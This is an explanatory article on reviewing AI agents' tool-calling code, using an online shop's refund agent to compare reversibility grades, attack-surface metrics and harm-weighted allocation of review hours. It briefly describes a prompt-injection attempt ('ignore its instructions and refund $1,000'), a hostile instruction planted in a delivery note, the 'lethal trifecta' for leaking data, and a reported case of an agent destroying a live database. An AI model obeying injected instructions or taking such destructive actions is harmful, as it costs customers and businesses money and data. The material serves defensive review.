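# Directing safety review toward the points where AI systems act on the world

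## How AI agents act on the world, and what a safety review can examine

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that it can call repeatedly to pursue a task. A tool is a function that reads data, computes something or changes something outside the agent. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move money. A safety review, or audit, examines such a system's code, configuration and behaviour for ways it could cause harm.

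An agent's tools limit what it can do. Without a tool for sending email, for example, an agent can draft a message but not send it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 public tools by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, but that whether this tendency leads to a deleted database depends on the tools the agent can use. A safety reviewer therefore has reason to examine the ordinary code around the model as well as the model itself.

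### From text to action

A language model only produces text. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software has to turn the text into an action, and it does so in a loop:

1. The application sends the model the conversation, its instructions and a description of each tool.
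2. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured piece of text with the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
3. The application's code parses the call, finds the function with that name and runs it.
4. The application adds the function's result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

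Step 3 is where things outside the agent change, and the code for it can be very short. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developers' guide, includes an example of about a dozen lines. If the model calls the email tool, the code sends an email to whatever address the model supplied, without checking it. Omitting that check is fine in a teaching example but would be a serious concern in a bank's software.

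The model receives a tool's description but not its code. If a programmer describes a tool as "archive the account" and the function deletes the account, the model cannot detect the mismatch. The model's provider runs some tools, such as web search, on its own computers. According to Anthropic, these calls are usually complete before the application receives any notice of them, so it cannot check them first.

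### One refund, from message to payment

For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with four tools: an order search, a reply formatter that puts the model's draft into the shop's email layout, a refund tool, and a tool that deletes customer accounts. When the model finishes, the shop's code emails the formatted reply to the customer.

A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The model emits a call to the order search, which returns the order number and the price. It then emits a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount, $40. The shop's code parses the call and runs three checks: the order must belong to the customer who is logged in, the amount must not exceed the price, and any refund above $100 must wait for an employee. This refund passes, so the code looks up the original payment and sends a request to the shop's payment company.

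Suppose that company is Stripe. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the request carries the payment's ID and, for a partial refund, an amount in cents. The refund function must therefore convert 40 to 4000. If the programmer forgot this, the customer gets 40 cents. If the programmer left the amount out, Stripe refunds the whole payment. The lamp customer would still get the right amount, but a customer owed $5 on a $900 sofa would get $900. A reviewer who reads only the prompt and the model's output would find neither mistake. Stripe passes the request to the customer's bank, and the money arrives roughly five to ten business days later.

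An effect point is a place in the code where the system changes something outside itself or discloses information. The shop's agent has three: the line that sends the refund request, the line that deletes an account and the line that emails the reply. An effect path is the chain of code from an input or model output to an effect point. The refund's effect path runs from the customer's message through the model, the parser and the checks to the refund request. A guard is a check on an effect path that can block or limit the effect.

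Guards can be placed anywhere along the path. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In that design, classifiers and text filters examine the message before the refund function runs. The shop's three checks come later, and Stripe's own rules come last. Stripe limits a refund to the original charge and sends the money only to the payment method the customer used. Even if every check in the shop were missing, Stripe would block a $1,000 refund on a $40 lamp. But it would allow one for a customer who bought a $1,000 laptop and kept it, because Stripe has no way to judge whether a refund is deserved.

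By default, OpenAI's toolkit runs such checks alongside the agent and raises an error when one fails. If a check finishes after the agent has sent the refund request, it is not a guard in the sense above, even if it has that name in the code.

Sometimes it is safer to have code, rather than the model, supply an argument to a function. If the application already knows which order the conversation concerns, OpenAI advises developers to give the model a refund function with no order argument and let the code fill it in, so the model can't specify the wrong order.

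### Grading effects by whether anyone can undo them

Some effects are much easier to live with than others. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four grades, building on database research from 1987 into "sagas", long transactions made of steps that each have a compensating step. Write exec(*a*) for the change that action *a* makes to the world. The action is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

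exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id,

meaning that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves everything as it was. If no exact inverse exists, a further action may still lead to an acceptable state at some cost. If there is no such action, or its cost is prohibitive, the effect is irreversible.

| Grade | What it takes to undo | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, since nothing changed | Searching the orders |
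| Reversible | An exact inverse | Marking an account as closed, then reopening it |
| Reversible at a cost | A further action that leaves an acceptable state | Refunding the wrong order, when the customer agrees to pay again |
| Irreversible | No action at an acceptable cost | Deleting an account that has no backup |

(Zhai and colleagues call the first grade "idempotent", a word that programmers normally use for actions that are safe to repeat. Deleting an account twice has the same result as deleting it once, so deletion is idempotent in the normal sense and can still be irreversible.)

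Other schemes classify reversibility differently. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add a fifth grade for effects that only another person, an outside process or unbounded effort can repair. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, lists financial transactions, deletions and sent communications as irreversible in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. That list is useful as a first pass, but the same action can have different grades in different settings.

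If a shop has no backup of a deleted customer account, for example, the account is gone. If it has one, the grade depends on three conditions that Waghmare and Sufi set for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider must have seen the changed state or acted on it. A nightly backup meets the first condition only for data that existed when the backup ran, and the third fails if a warehouse has already responded to the deletion by cancelling the customer's parcel.

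Restoring can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit files, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. The later edit disappeared in all eight cases. A more careful procedure, which merged the two versions, kept the later edit in the four cases where it was in a different paragraph, and did not proceed in the four where both edits touched the same line. In the shop's case, restoring last night's whole database would bring back the deleted account but erase today's orders. Backups may also fail to recover all the data. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that an agent mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups recovered only part of the data.

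A refund becomes harder to reverse as time passes. Stripe lets shops cancel some card refunds for a short while, but only by hand in its web dashboard, so an agent that issues a refund by mistake can't cancel it through the same interface. After that, the shop has to rely on the customer's willingness to return the money.

### Why disclosure counts as irreversible

The order search changes no records, but it can still contribute to permanent harm. Suppose a stranger writes to the shop, claims to be the lamp's buyer and asks where the parcel went, and the reply includes the buyer's home address. Restoring a backup wouldn't help, because the shop lost no data and the stranger would still know the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message afterwards.

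A reviewer who grades tools one at a time could miss this. The search is read-only, the formatter only rearranges text, and a reply email looks harmless. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard through which programs offer tools to agents. Its maintainers (2026) point to a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's agent has all three, so a reviewer should grade the whole path from the search to the email as irreversible.

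Some evidence suggests that grading paths catches more attacks. Waghmare and Sufi took recorded runs of an agent and calculated where different approval rules would have paused it. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that pauses before any action that writes data would have paused 18 of those actions. A rule that also pauses before web requests to unapproved addresses, once the agent has read data, would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have added only nine pauses to the first rule's 1,895. However, all eleven additional catches depend on treating a web request as a way to leak data, and the runs come from a single, fairly old model, so 29 out of 29 is not a general success rate.

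The grades are judgements, and people will disagree about them. When Sufi re-rated 148 tools from the pair's draft list, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. The two sets of ratings differed partly in their assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it. Writing the assumptions next to a grade makes it more useful.

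A grade also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A mistaken $2 refund does little harm, though it may be irreversible, while wrongly closing an account can cause its owner a week of trouble even though the account can be reopened.

### What a reviewer can look at

The shop's reviewer has at least seven kinds of material to work with:

- Prompts, meaning the instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives. A refund policy may have gaps, or a description may not match its function.
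- The model's behaviour. The reviewer can run the agent on honest and hostile test conversations and record which calls it emits.
- Tool code, including the parser and the guards. The error with the cents is here.
- Permissions. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server with one general tool for writing data, which covers operations as different as creating a coupon and refunding a payment. The name of that tool reveals little about what an agent can do with it, and the permissions on the agent's access key reveal much more.
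- Configuration, such as which tools are on and which calls wait for a person. Stripe's server requires human confirmation to create a refund, but its list shows no such requirement for cancelling a subscription. Tools can also carry labels such as "read-only". These are only hints, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers stress, and a dishonest server can put that label on a tool that deletes files.
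- Logs of past calls and their arguments. They show which paths the agent has used, though not what it could do on a path it hasn't used yet.
- Recovery arrangements: backups, cancellation windows and the people with authority to use them. Researchers have paid these little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a mechanism for rolling back changes in only 27 of 435 works. The shop's reviewer can delete a test account and try to get it back.

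Reviewers don't have time to examine all of this closely. An afternoon spent on the wording of the prompt leaves less time for the refund function, so they have to divide their time, ideally according to how likely each part is to fail and how much harm a failure would do.

The argument for spending much of that time on effect paths is that the agent can't move money, delete an account or reveal an address without running one of three lines of code. A good guard at such a line can stop a bad action whether it began with a model error, a hostile customer or a bug. But a guard can check only the information that reaches it. If the order search returns the wrong one of a customer's two orders, the refund can pass every check and still be wrong. How much harm a deletion does may also depend on whether there is a backup, which can't be seen from the path. How much time to spend on effect paths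 therefore depends on how often failures begin in code far from any effect point, and on how many of them a guard at the effect point would catch.

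## Attack-surface metrics: how they are calculated and how well they predict vulnerabilities

Since the early 2000s, security researchers have studied a similar question, which is whether a program's vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit, cluster in the code that outsiders can reach. A system's attack surface is the set of parts that an attacker can use to enter it and cause damage, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it. These measurements could help a reviewer decide where to look, but they cover the ways into a program as well as the ways out, and they rest on the assumption that somebody is trying to do damage.

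### Howard's list

In 2003 Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, listed 17 "attack vectors", features of Windows that attackers were likely to use. They included open sockets (points where a program listens for network connections), services with full control of the machine, guest accounts, and files that anyone could change. Howard gave each feature a weight, counted how often it occurred and added up the weighted counts. The total, called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, was a way to compare versions of Windows.

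In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three features for scripting languages and published the calculation in full. An open socket counts 1.0. An installed service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs as an administrator. A service that runs by default as an administrator therefore counts 2.1, about five times as much as one that does neither.

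Attack-surface metrics count features such as open sockets, which anyone can count without knowing where the bugs are. Howard and colleagues argued that a bug count leaves out the bugs nobody has found yet, one of which an attacker may exploit, and that it gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

By this measure, Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 in its default configuration and 395.4 after an administrator followed a security checklist. The score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm did not affect machines in these locked-down configurations, which is consistent with their lower scores. Lower scores were expected, because following the checklists involves switching off many of the features that the score counts.

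Howard and colleagues warned readers not to give the total score too much weight. A system with many open sockets and no guest accounts could get the same total as one with few open sockets and several guest accounts. They thought it more useful to compare counts feature by feature. They also called it "a big mistake" to compare the scores of Windows and Linux, since the two systems have different features and face different threats.

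### Counting the ways in and out

Howard's list depended on an expert's memory of past attacks on Windows, so it was hard to apply to anything else. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced the list with definitions that fit any program. To measure a program, a reviewer goes through four steps:

1. Find the entry points and exit points. An entry point is a function (a "method", in their terms) that receives data from a user, another program or storage. If it passes the data to a second function, that function is an indirect entry point, and so on down the chain. Exit points are the same in reverse: they send data out, either directly or through another function.
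2. Find the channels, such as sockets, and the untrusted data items. These are files, database records and other stored data that the program reads or writes and an attacker can also use.
3. Give every item on these lists a ratio of damage potential to effort. For a function, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the function gains that privilege. Effort is the level of access that the attacker must have before using it.
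4. Add up the ratios separately for methods *M*, channels *C* and data items *I*.

The result has three parts:

⟨ Σ der(*m*), Σ der(*c*), Σ der(*d*) ⟩

where der is the damage-effort ratio and the sums run over the methods *m* in *M*, the channels *c* in *C* and the data items *d* in *I*.

Exit points include effect points, such as the line that sends the shop's refund request. They also include a lot of harmless code, such as a function that writes a line to a log file.

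Manadhata and colleagues relate the sum to risk exposure, which adds up each possible event's probability times its consequences. The probability here is the chance that a function has an exploitable flaw. Since that is difficult to estimate, they cautiously set it to 1 for every function. As a result, a function tested for twenty years scores the same as one written yesterday if both have the same privilege and access rights. The score therefore measures exposure, and a high score doesn't imply that the code has many flaws.

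### Two file servers compared

In *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the method to ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two file-transfer servers with fewer than 30,000 lines of code each. They looked for every function that calls a standard C input or output function, then worked out which privilege it runs with and whether a user must log in to reach it.

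They gave "root" privilege, which means full control of the machine, a value of 5 and an ordinary user's privilege a value of 3. On the effort side, functions that only logged-in users can reach got a 3, and functions open to anonymous users, guests or people who haven't logged in got a 1. For Wu-FTPD, the sum over methods works out as follows:

| Privilege | Who can reach the function | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
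|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root (5) | Logged-in users (3) | 11 | 5/3 | 18.33 |
| Root (5) | Anyone, before logging in (1) | 39 | 5 | 195.00 |
| Ordinary user (3) | Logged-in users (3) | 14 | 1 | 14.00 |
| Ordinary user (3) | Anonymous users (1) | 14 | 3 | 42.00 |
| Ordinary user (3) | Guests (1) | 41 | 3 | 123.00 |
| Total | | | | 392.33 |

About half of the total comes from the second row, the code that runs with full control of the machine and that anyone can reach without a password. A security reviewer with only one afternoon for Wu-FTPD could reasonably start there.

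The full result is ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩ for Wu-FTPD and ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ for ProFTPD. ProFTPD therefore looks safer on methods, equal on channels and slightly worse on data. Its first number seems to be an error, since the published counts and weights give 322.00, but the correction doesn't change the ranking. Manadhata and colleagues do not combine the three numbers. They leave the administrator to decide which matters most on a given machine.

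The numbers are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. The researchers could not find a tool that traces data from one function to the next, so they left out the indirect entry and exit points of both file servers. They based the weights on their own knowledge of the programs and of Unix security.

They also tested how changing the weights affects the results. In one run, they set root at 37 and ProFTPD's special account at 20, kept an ordinary user at 3, and widened the gaps between the access levels. ProFTPD then scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, which reversed their ranking. Two mail servers they also measured kept their order under almost any weights, because one had far more entry and exit points than the other.

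They advise choosing a medium gap between privilege levels so that neither privilege nor access dominates the outcome. That is sensible, but a gap chosen this way isn't based on how much more damage an attacker can do as root, which the weights are supposed to represent.

### What the theorem proves

The formal model comes with a theorem. Suppose that system A's attack surface contains everything in system B's, plus at least one more function, channel or data item, and that everything else is equal. Then

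attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B).

Every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks. This is because A can do everything that B can, so any sequence of actions possible with B is also possible with A. If A has an extra function, at least one sequence includes it, and that sequence is impossible with B. A similar argument applies if A has an extra channel or data item.

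This result is weaker than it may sound, mainly because Manadhata and colleagues define a potential attack as any sequence of actions in which the system takes input or produces output. A customer who logs in and downloads their own file has carried out a potential attack under this definition. The theorem is about opportunities, so it doesn't follow that anyone will attack A more often or that the attacks will do more harm.

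The theorem also applies only when one surface contains the other. That is often true of two versions of the same program, when developers have added features and removed none. ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD are separate programs with different functions, so the theorem does not cover them, and Wu-FTPD's larger total does not prove that it admits more attacks.

A second theorem covers changes to damage potential and effort. If developers give a function more privilege or make it easier to reach, the system allows at least as many potential attacks as before, but not necessarily more. Neither theorem justifies adding up the ratios and comparing the sums.

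Manadhata and colleagues themselves give an example where the sum misleads. One system has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first has the larger total but is intuitively more secure. They set the problem aside because they only compare similar systems, in which they don't expect such extremes. That is harder to do for agents, because one agent can easily have both a tool that looks up opening hours and a tool that deletes accounts.

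### Do the scores match real vulnerabilities?

Manadhata and colleagues checked the parts of their method in two ways, one of which was a survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators. In the survey, 95% agreed that methods and channels belong in the measurement, and 85% agreed that data items do. Fewer (70%) agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a method, channel or data item, and 20% disagreed. There was no clear majority for rating channels by protocol or data items by type. The survey is a useful check for obvious mistakes, but the opinions of 20 administrators can't establish that the scores predict anything.

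They also analysed 110 security bulletins that Microsoft published between 2004 and 2006. Vulnerabilities in functions with more privilege had higher severity ratings, and vulnerabilities that required more access had lower ones. Both relationships were statistically strong, but they were to be expected, because Microsoft based the ratings on a vulnerability's impact and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are very close to damage potential and effort. Every bulletin describes a flaw, so the data can't show whether functions with high ratios of damage potential to effort are more likely to have flaws than functions with low ones.

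The researchers say that they did not validate particular results, such as the ranking of the file servers. Their most persuasive evidence may be an anecdote about the Sasser worm, which spread through a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. The case illustrates well why a smaller attack surface can help, although the researchers picked it after the event.

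### Using crashes to find reachable code

Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015), at Microsoft and North Carolina State University, ran a more direct test in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*. When a program crashes, the computer can save a stack trace, a list of the functions that were in the middle of running. If a user's actions led to the crash, the user's input probably reached those functions. The researchers therefore used stack traces to estimate the attack surface of Windows 8. They collected crash reports, removed those caused by faulty hardware, and counted any code that appeared in a trace as part of the attack surface. Then they checked how many of the known vulnerabilities were in that code.

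They did this for binaries, the compiled files that make up Windows:

| Source of the crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Programs without administrator rights | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| The kernel, the core of Windows | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Tests with random or malformed input | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| The first two sources combined | 48.4% | 94.6% |

(The first two shares of binaries add up to only 47.3%, so at least one of the published figures is slightly off.)

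About half of the binaries were on the attack surface, and they contained about 95% of the known vulnerabilities, or about 19 times as many per binary as the rest. Kernel crashes were the better guide for a team with very little time, because the binaries they identified made up only 7% of the total but contained 41% of the vulnerabilities.

These figures may overstate how much crash data helps direct review. They give the share of binaries flagged, not the share of code. Large binaries have more places for both crashes and vulnerabilities, so the flagged half may contain much more than half of the code, and reviewing only that half may save less time than it seems. A single binary can also contain hundreds of source files. The test also uses only known vulnerabilities. If security teams look harder at code that crashes, they will find more vulnerabilities there, even if it has no more than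 other code.

Knowing the attack surface also did little to improve predictions of which code is vulnerable. Theisen and colleagues trained a statistical model on measurements such as the size and complexity of the code and how often programmers had changed it. The model found 7% of the vulnerable binaries when applied to all binaries, and 10% of those on the attack surface when both training and testing were restricted to it. In both cases, about half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable. For source files, the share it found rose from 2% to 5%. So the surface was a good first filter, but a reviewer could not use either version of the model to decide which of the remaining binaries to open first.

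The technique seems to work beyond Windows. In a trial on the Firefox browser, the 8.4% of source files it placed on the attack surface contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities, a much sharper concentration than in the Windows binaries. In *BP*, a later study of Firefox, Theisen, Sohn and colleagues collected 271 vulnerable files and found 85.3% of them on the surface. Companies smaller than Microsoft can also gather enough crashes to use the technique. *BP* summarises an earlier result from *Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017), in which a random tenth of the crash data covered only about 3% fewer vulnerabilities than the full set.

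In the Firefox study, Theisen and colleagues also found no difference in severity between vulnerabilities on and off the surface, using Mozilla's four-level ratings. This result matters more for a reviewer who cares about harm. Only about 40 of the vulnerable files were off the surface, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But as far as the evidence goes, reachable code was more likely to have a known vulnerability, and its vulnerabilities were no more severe.

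The crash studies sort code into reachable and unreachable, with no weights for privilege or access. Their results support the idea that reachable code deserves more attention. The studies never calculate the damage-effort ratio, so they provide no evidence for it.

### One term, many meanings

"Attack surface" has variously meant a weighted list of Windows features, three sums of ratios, and the set of code that has crashed. *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 644 works that use the term and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. Another 48 works each gave their own definition. Only 41 works used the term at the level of functions, files or binaries, where a code reviewer would need it.

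The reviewers sorted the definitions cited in other works into six themes, and the choice of definition matters in practice. If the online shop introduces its rule that refunds above $100 must wait for an employee, its attack surface changes under definitions that equate the attack surface with a system's defences. It doesn't change under Manadhata's definition, because the refund function still exists and the same people can reach it. Some definitions include only vulnerabilities that users can reach, so a program without vulnerabilities would have no attack surface. It therefore makes sense to ask what a company counted when it claims to have reduced its product's attack surface.

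A scoring proposal from 2025 keeps the damage-effort ratio, starts from the findings of a source-code analysis tool, adds information from public catalogues of vulnerabilities and common weaknesses, and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1. Using data on real vulnerabilities addresses one of the main gaps in the 2007 method, which ignored how likely a flaw was. But while a single number is easy to put on a dashboard, it is hard to act on because it doesn't show which features produced it, a limitation that Howard and his co-authors noted in their own total.

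### Scoring the shop's agent

The shop's agent has five functions to score: order search, reply formatter, refund, deletion and email. Suppose they all run under one ordinary account on the shop's server, and only logged-in customers can use the chat. With the weights from the file servers, each function has a ratio of 3/3 = 1. If each counts once, the total for methods is 5.

The score responds sensibly to some changes to the shop. If the shop opened the chat to people who hadn't logged in, each ratio would rise to 3 and the total to 15. The higher score would reflect an added risk, since strangers could then ask for refunds.

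Removing the deletion function would lower the total from 5 to 4, but so would removing the formatter, which only rearranges text. If a programmer removed all three checks on refunds, the total would still be 5.

A weakness of the metric is that it uses privilege as a proxy for damage. This is reasonable on a Unix machine, because an attacker with root can read, change or destroy anything on it. Manadhata and colleagues estimated only this kind of technical damage, not financial loss, although they note that the framework could include it. In the shop, a bad refund does its harm through Stripe, regardless of which server account the function runs under.

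A reviewer could instead score the permissions on the agent's Stripe key, which would at least distinguish reading payments from refunding them. But even an accurate list of permissions doesn't show whether anyone can reverse an action such as deleting an account.

One could also replace privilege with a grade for irreversibility, say 1 for a read-only function and 100 for one whose effects are permanent. This would be closer to what the shop needs, but the ranking would still depend on weights that nobody had measured, as it did for the file servers. The total would also still be a problem, because a hundred read-only lookup tools would add as much to it as one function that permanently deletes accounts. For an agent, the largest single ratio is probably a better guide than the total.

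Entry points cause a different difficulty because the model reads both the customer's message and whatever the order search returns, including any delivery note a customer typed months ago. A hostile instruction in that note could influence the next tool call. Under the recursive definition, each function that takes an argument from the model is therefore an indirect entry point for any text the model has read.

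In a file server, a reviewer may be able to show that a particular input never reaches a particular function. This is much harder when a model sits between the two, except where ordinary code supplies the argument, as OpenAI recommends for the order number. Almost all tool code ends up on the attack surface, so knowing that a function is on it does little to help the reviewer choose what to examine. The exit points still differ, because only some lead to a payment, a deletion or a disclosure.

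Finally, the shop can suffer harm without any attacker. The dollars-to-cents mistake would affect honest customers, so there is no attacker's effort to put in the ratio. Requiring a login would lower the score without fixing the mistake. A login also would not have stopped the agent that accidentally destroyed a live database.

The early theory allowed for such cases. In Howard and colleagues' model, the "threat" could be an environmental failure due to "benign or malicious actions". But they weighted opportunities to attack Windows, and Manadhata's ratio divides by an attacker's effort. Neither score has a term for a mistake by an honest user, a programmer or the AI model.

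## Dividing review time by the harm a component can cause

To account for honest mistakes, a reviewer can estimate how likely each part of a system is to contain a defect, how much harm that defect would cause, and how quickly review finds defects. These three estimates are enough to divide a fixed number of review hours among the parts. The model below is only an illustration, and its figures for the online shop are invented.

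### A model of review hours

Suppose a component has a serious defect with probability *p*, and that missing the defect would cost *c*. Before any review, the expected loss is *p*·*c*, the component's risk exposure. (The damage-effort ratio leaves out *p*.) If each hour of review removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the expected loss after *h* hours is

*p* · *c* · exp(−*k*·*h*)

where *k* describes how easy the component is to inspect. At *k* = 0.2, an hour of review has about an 18% chance of finding a defect that is there. At *k* = 0.5, the chance is about 39%.

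Differentiating this gives the value of a little more time on the component:

*k* · *p* · *c* · exp(−*k*·*h*)

The rule is to spend each hour on the component where this number is largest. The number falls as a component gets more review, so eventually two components tie, and the reviewer then divides the time to keep them tied. Any other division would leave a higher total loss, because moving a few minutes to the component with the larger number would reduce it.

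De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called this kind of allocation the fundamental problem of search theory and noted that it had already been solved for exponential detection. De Guenin found the exponential assumption fairly realistic for many military searches, but with "definite drawbacks" elsewhere. Code review may be one of those other cases, because a reviewer who wrongly believes that Stripe counts in dollars can read the refund function eight times and miss the same mistake every time.

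### Twelve hours on the shop's agent

To keep the sums short, this example leaves out the order search and the email.

| Component | *p* | *c* | *k* | Expected loss before review | Initial value of review, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply formatter | 0.4 | $1,000 | 0.5 | $400 | $200 |
| Refund path | 0.1 | $200,000 | 0.2 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Deletion path | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | 0.2 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

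The formatter is the most likely of the three to have a defect and the easiest to inspect, but its defects cause little harm. The first 4.6 hours go to the deletion path. By then, another hour there is worth $4,000, the same as an hour on the refund path, so the two paths share the remaining 7.4 hours equally. Review of the formatter would begin only after about 34.5 hours on the other two.

A reviewer who wanted to find as many defects as possible would use the same rule without *c*, and would divide the time very differently:

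| Aim | Formatter | Refund path | Deletion path | Expected loss left | Expected defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least loss | 0 h | 3.7 h | 8.3 h | $19,400 | 0.09 |
| Even split | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h | $31,500 | 0.43 |
| Most defects | 6.4 h | 4.5 h | 1.1 h | $48,600 | 0.45 |

The plan that finds the most defects finds nearly five times as many as the plan that minimises expected loss, but it leaves two and a half times as much expected loss. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of bugs they reported would therefore reward the plan that leaves more expected loss.

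### What happens when *p* or *k* is wrong

Suppose that the figures above are right except where the next table gives a different true value, and that the reviewer has misjudged the deletion path:

| True value | Reviewer's estimate | Hours on refund and deletion | Loss left | Loss left by the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.05 | 0.025 | 5.4 and 6.6 | $20,600 | $19,400 |
| *p* = 0.05 | 0.005 | 9.5 and 2.5 | $33,500 | $19,400 |
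| *k* = 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 and 8.3 | $31,700 | $31,700 |
| *k* = 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.7 and 8.3 | $52,300 | $50,600 |

Misestimating *p* by a factor of two barely matters, but a factor of ten makes the plan worse than splitting review time evenly.

Errors in *k* have a different effect. If *k* is really 0.1, the reviewer's plan is still almost exactly right, but the remaining loss is $31,700 rather than the $19,400 the reviewer expects. If *k* is only 0.02, reading the deletion code achieves so little that the best plan gives it 4.6 hours instead of 8.3.

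In that case, reducing *c* makes more sense. Suppose a tested backup cut the cost of a wrongful deletion from $1 million to $100,000. With the original *p* and *k*, twelve hours of review would then leave an expected loss of $6,400. Without the backup, reaching $6,400 would take another 11.5 hours of review, so the backup is worth having if the shop can set it up in less time.

The estimates also go out of date. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a related model to allocate a fixed number of software tests, and reallocates them when people start using the software differently. If many more customers began asking the shop to close their accounts, the deletion path should get more review hours than it got last year.

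### Ranking software without probabilities

Safety engineers have long had trouble estimating the probability *p*. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, normally combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because the probability that a single software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data".

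There are four grades of severity. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million, Critical from $1 million, Marginal from $100,000 and Negligible below that. (Injuries and environmental damage have their own thresholds.) Combining severity with control gives a level from 1 to 5:

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
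|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts, and nothing else can detect the problem and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator information for decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
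| 5. No safety impact | None of the above | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each level has a minimum amount of work:

- Level 1: analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing.
- Level 2: the same, without the code.
- Level 3: analysis of the requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing.
- Level 4: safety testing only.
- Level 5: nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety.

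A team that skips the work for level 1 must record a high risk, and the program manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A team that skips the work for level 4 records a low risk. Recording the risk is useful because it leaves evidence of what the team did not examine.

The standard is about control over hardware such as weapons, so applying it to a shop is an analogy. With the losses from the model, and a guess for the two functions it left out, the result might be:

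| Function | Severity | Control category | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Critical | 1, since nothing checks it | 1 |
| Refund up to $100 | Marginal | 2, since Stripe has its own limits | 3 |
| Refund above $100 | Marginal | 3, since an employee must approve it | 4 |
| Order search | Marginal, through wrong refunds | 4 | 4 |
| Reply formatter | Negligible | 4 | 4 |
| Email | Negligible in money | 1 | 4 |

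This puts deletion first, as the model did, but some of the grades could easily change. The deletion loss is exactly $1 million. If it were one dollar less, it would be Marginal and deletion would drop to level 3, where nobody has to read the code. The order search is in category 4 only if the AI model counts as the "operator". The standard's operator is a person who might notice that an order looks wrong, but the shop's model may go straight on to the refund.

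The email function is the hardest to classify because the severity table has no entry for privacy. If a violent ex-partner could use a disclosed address to find and kill a customer, the function would be Catastrophic and would move from level 4 to level 1.

The dollar thresholds are also too high for most shops. The Department of Defense allows programs to adapt the tables with formal approval, and one Air Force test complex has its own version of the software matrix. If the shop divided every threshold by ten, small refunds would move up to level 2.

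*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews the work of Anthony Cox, who proved that risk matrices can do worse than random choice. For example, the standard's ordinary matrix of severity and probability gives the same "Medium" rating to a $90,000 mishap that happens often and a $10 million mishap with a probability below one in a million, though the expected loss from the second is less than $10. The software matrix avoids this problem by leaving out probability, but it still treats losses of $1 million and $9 million alike.

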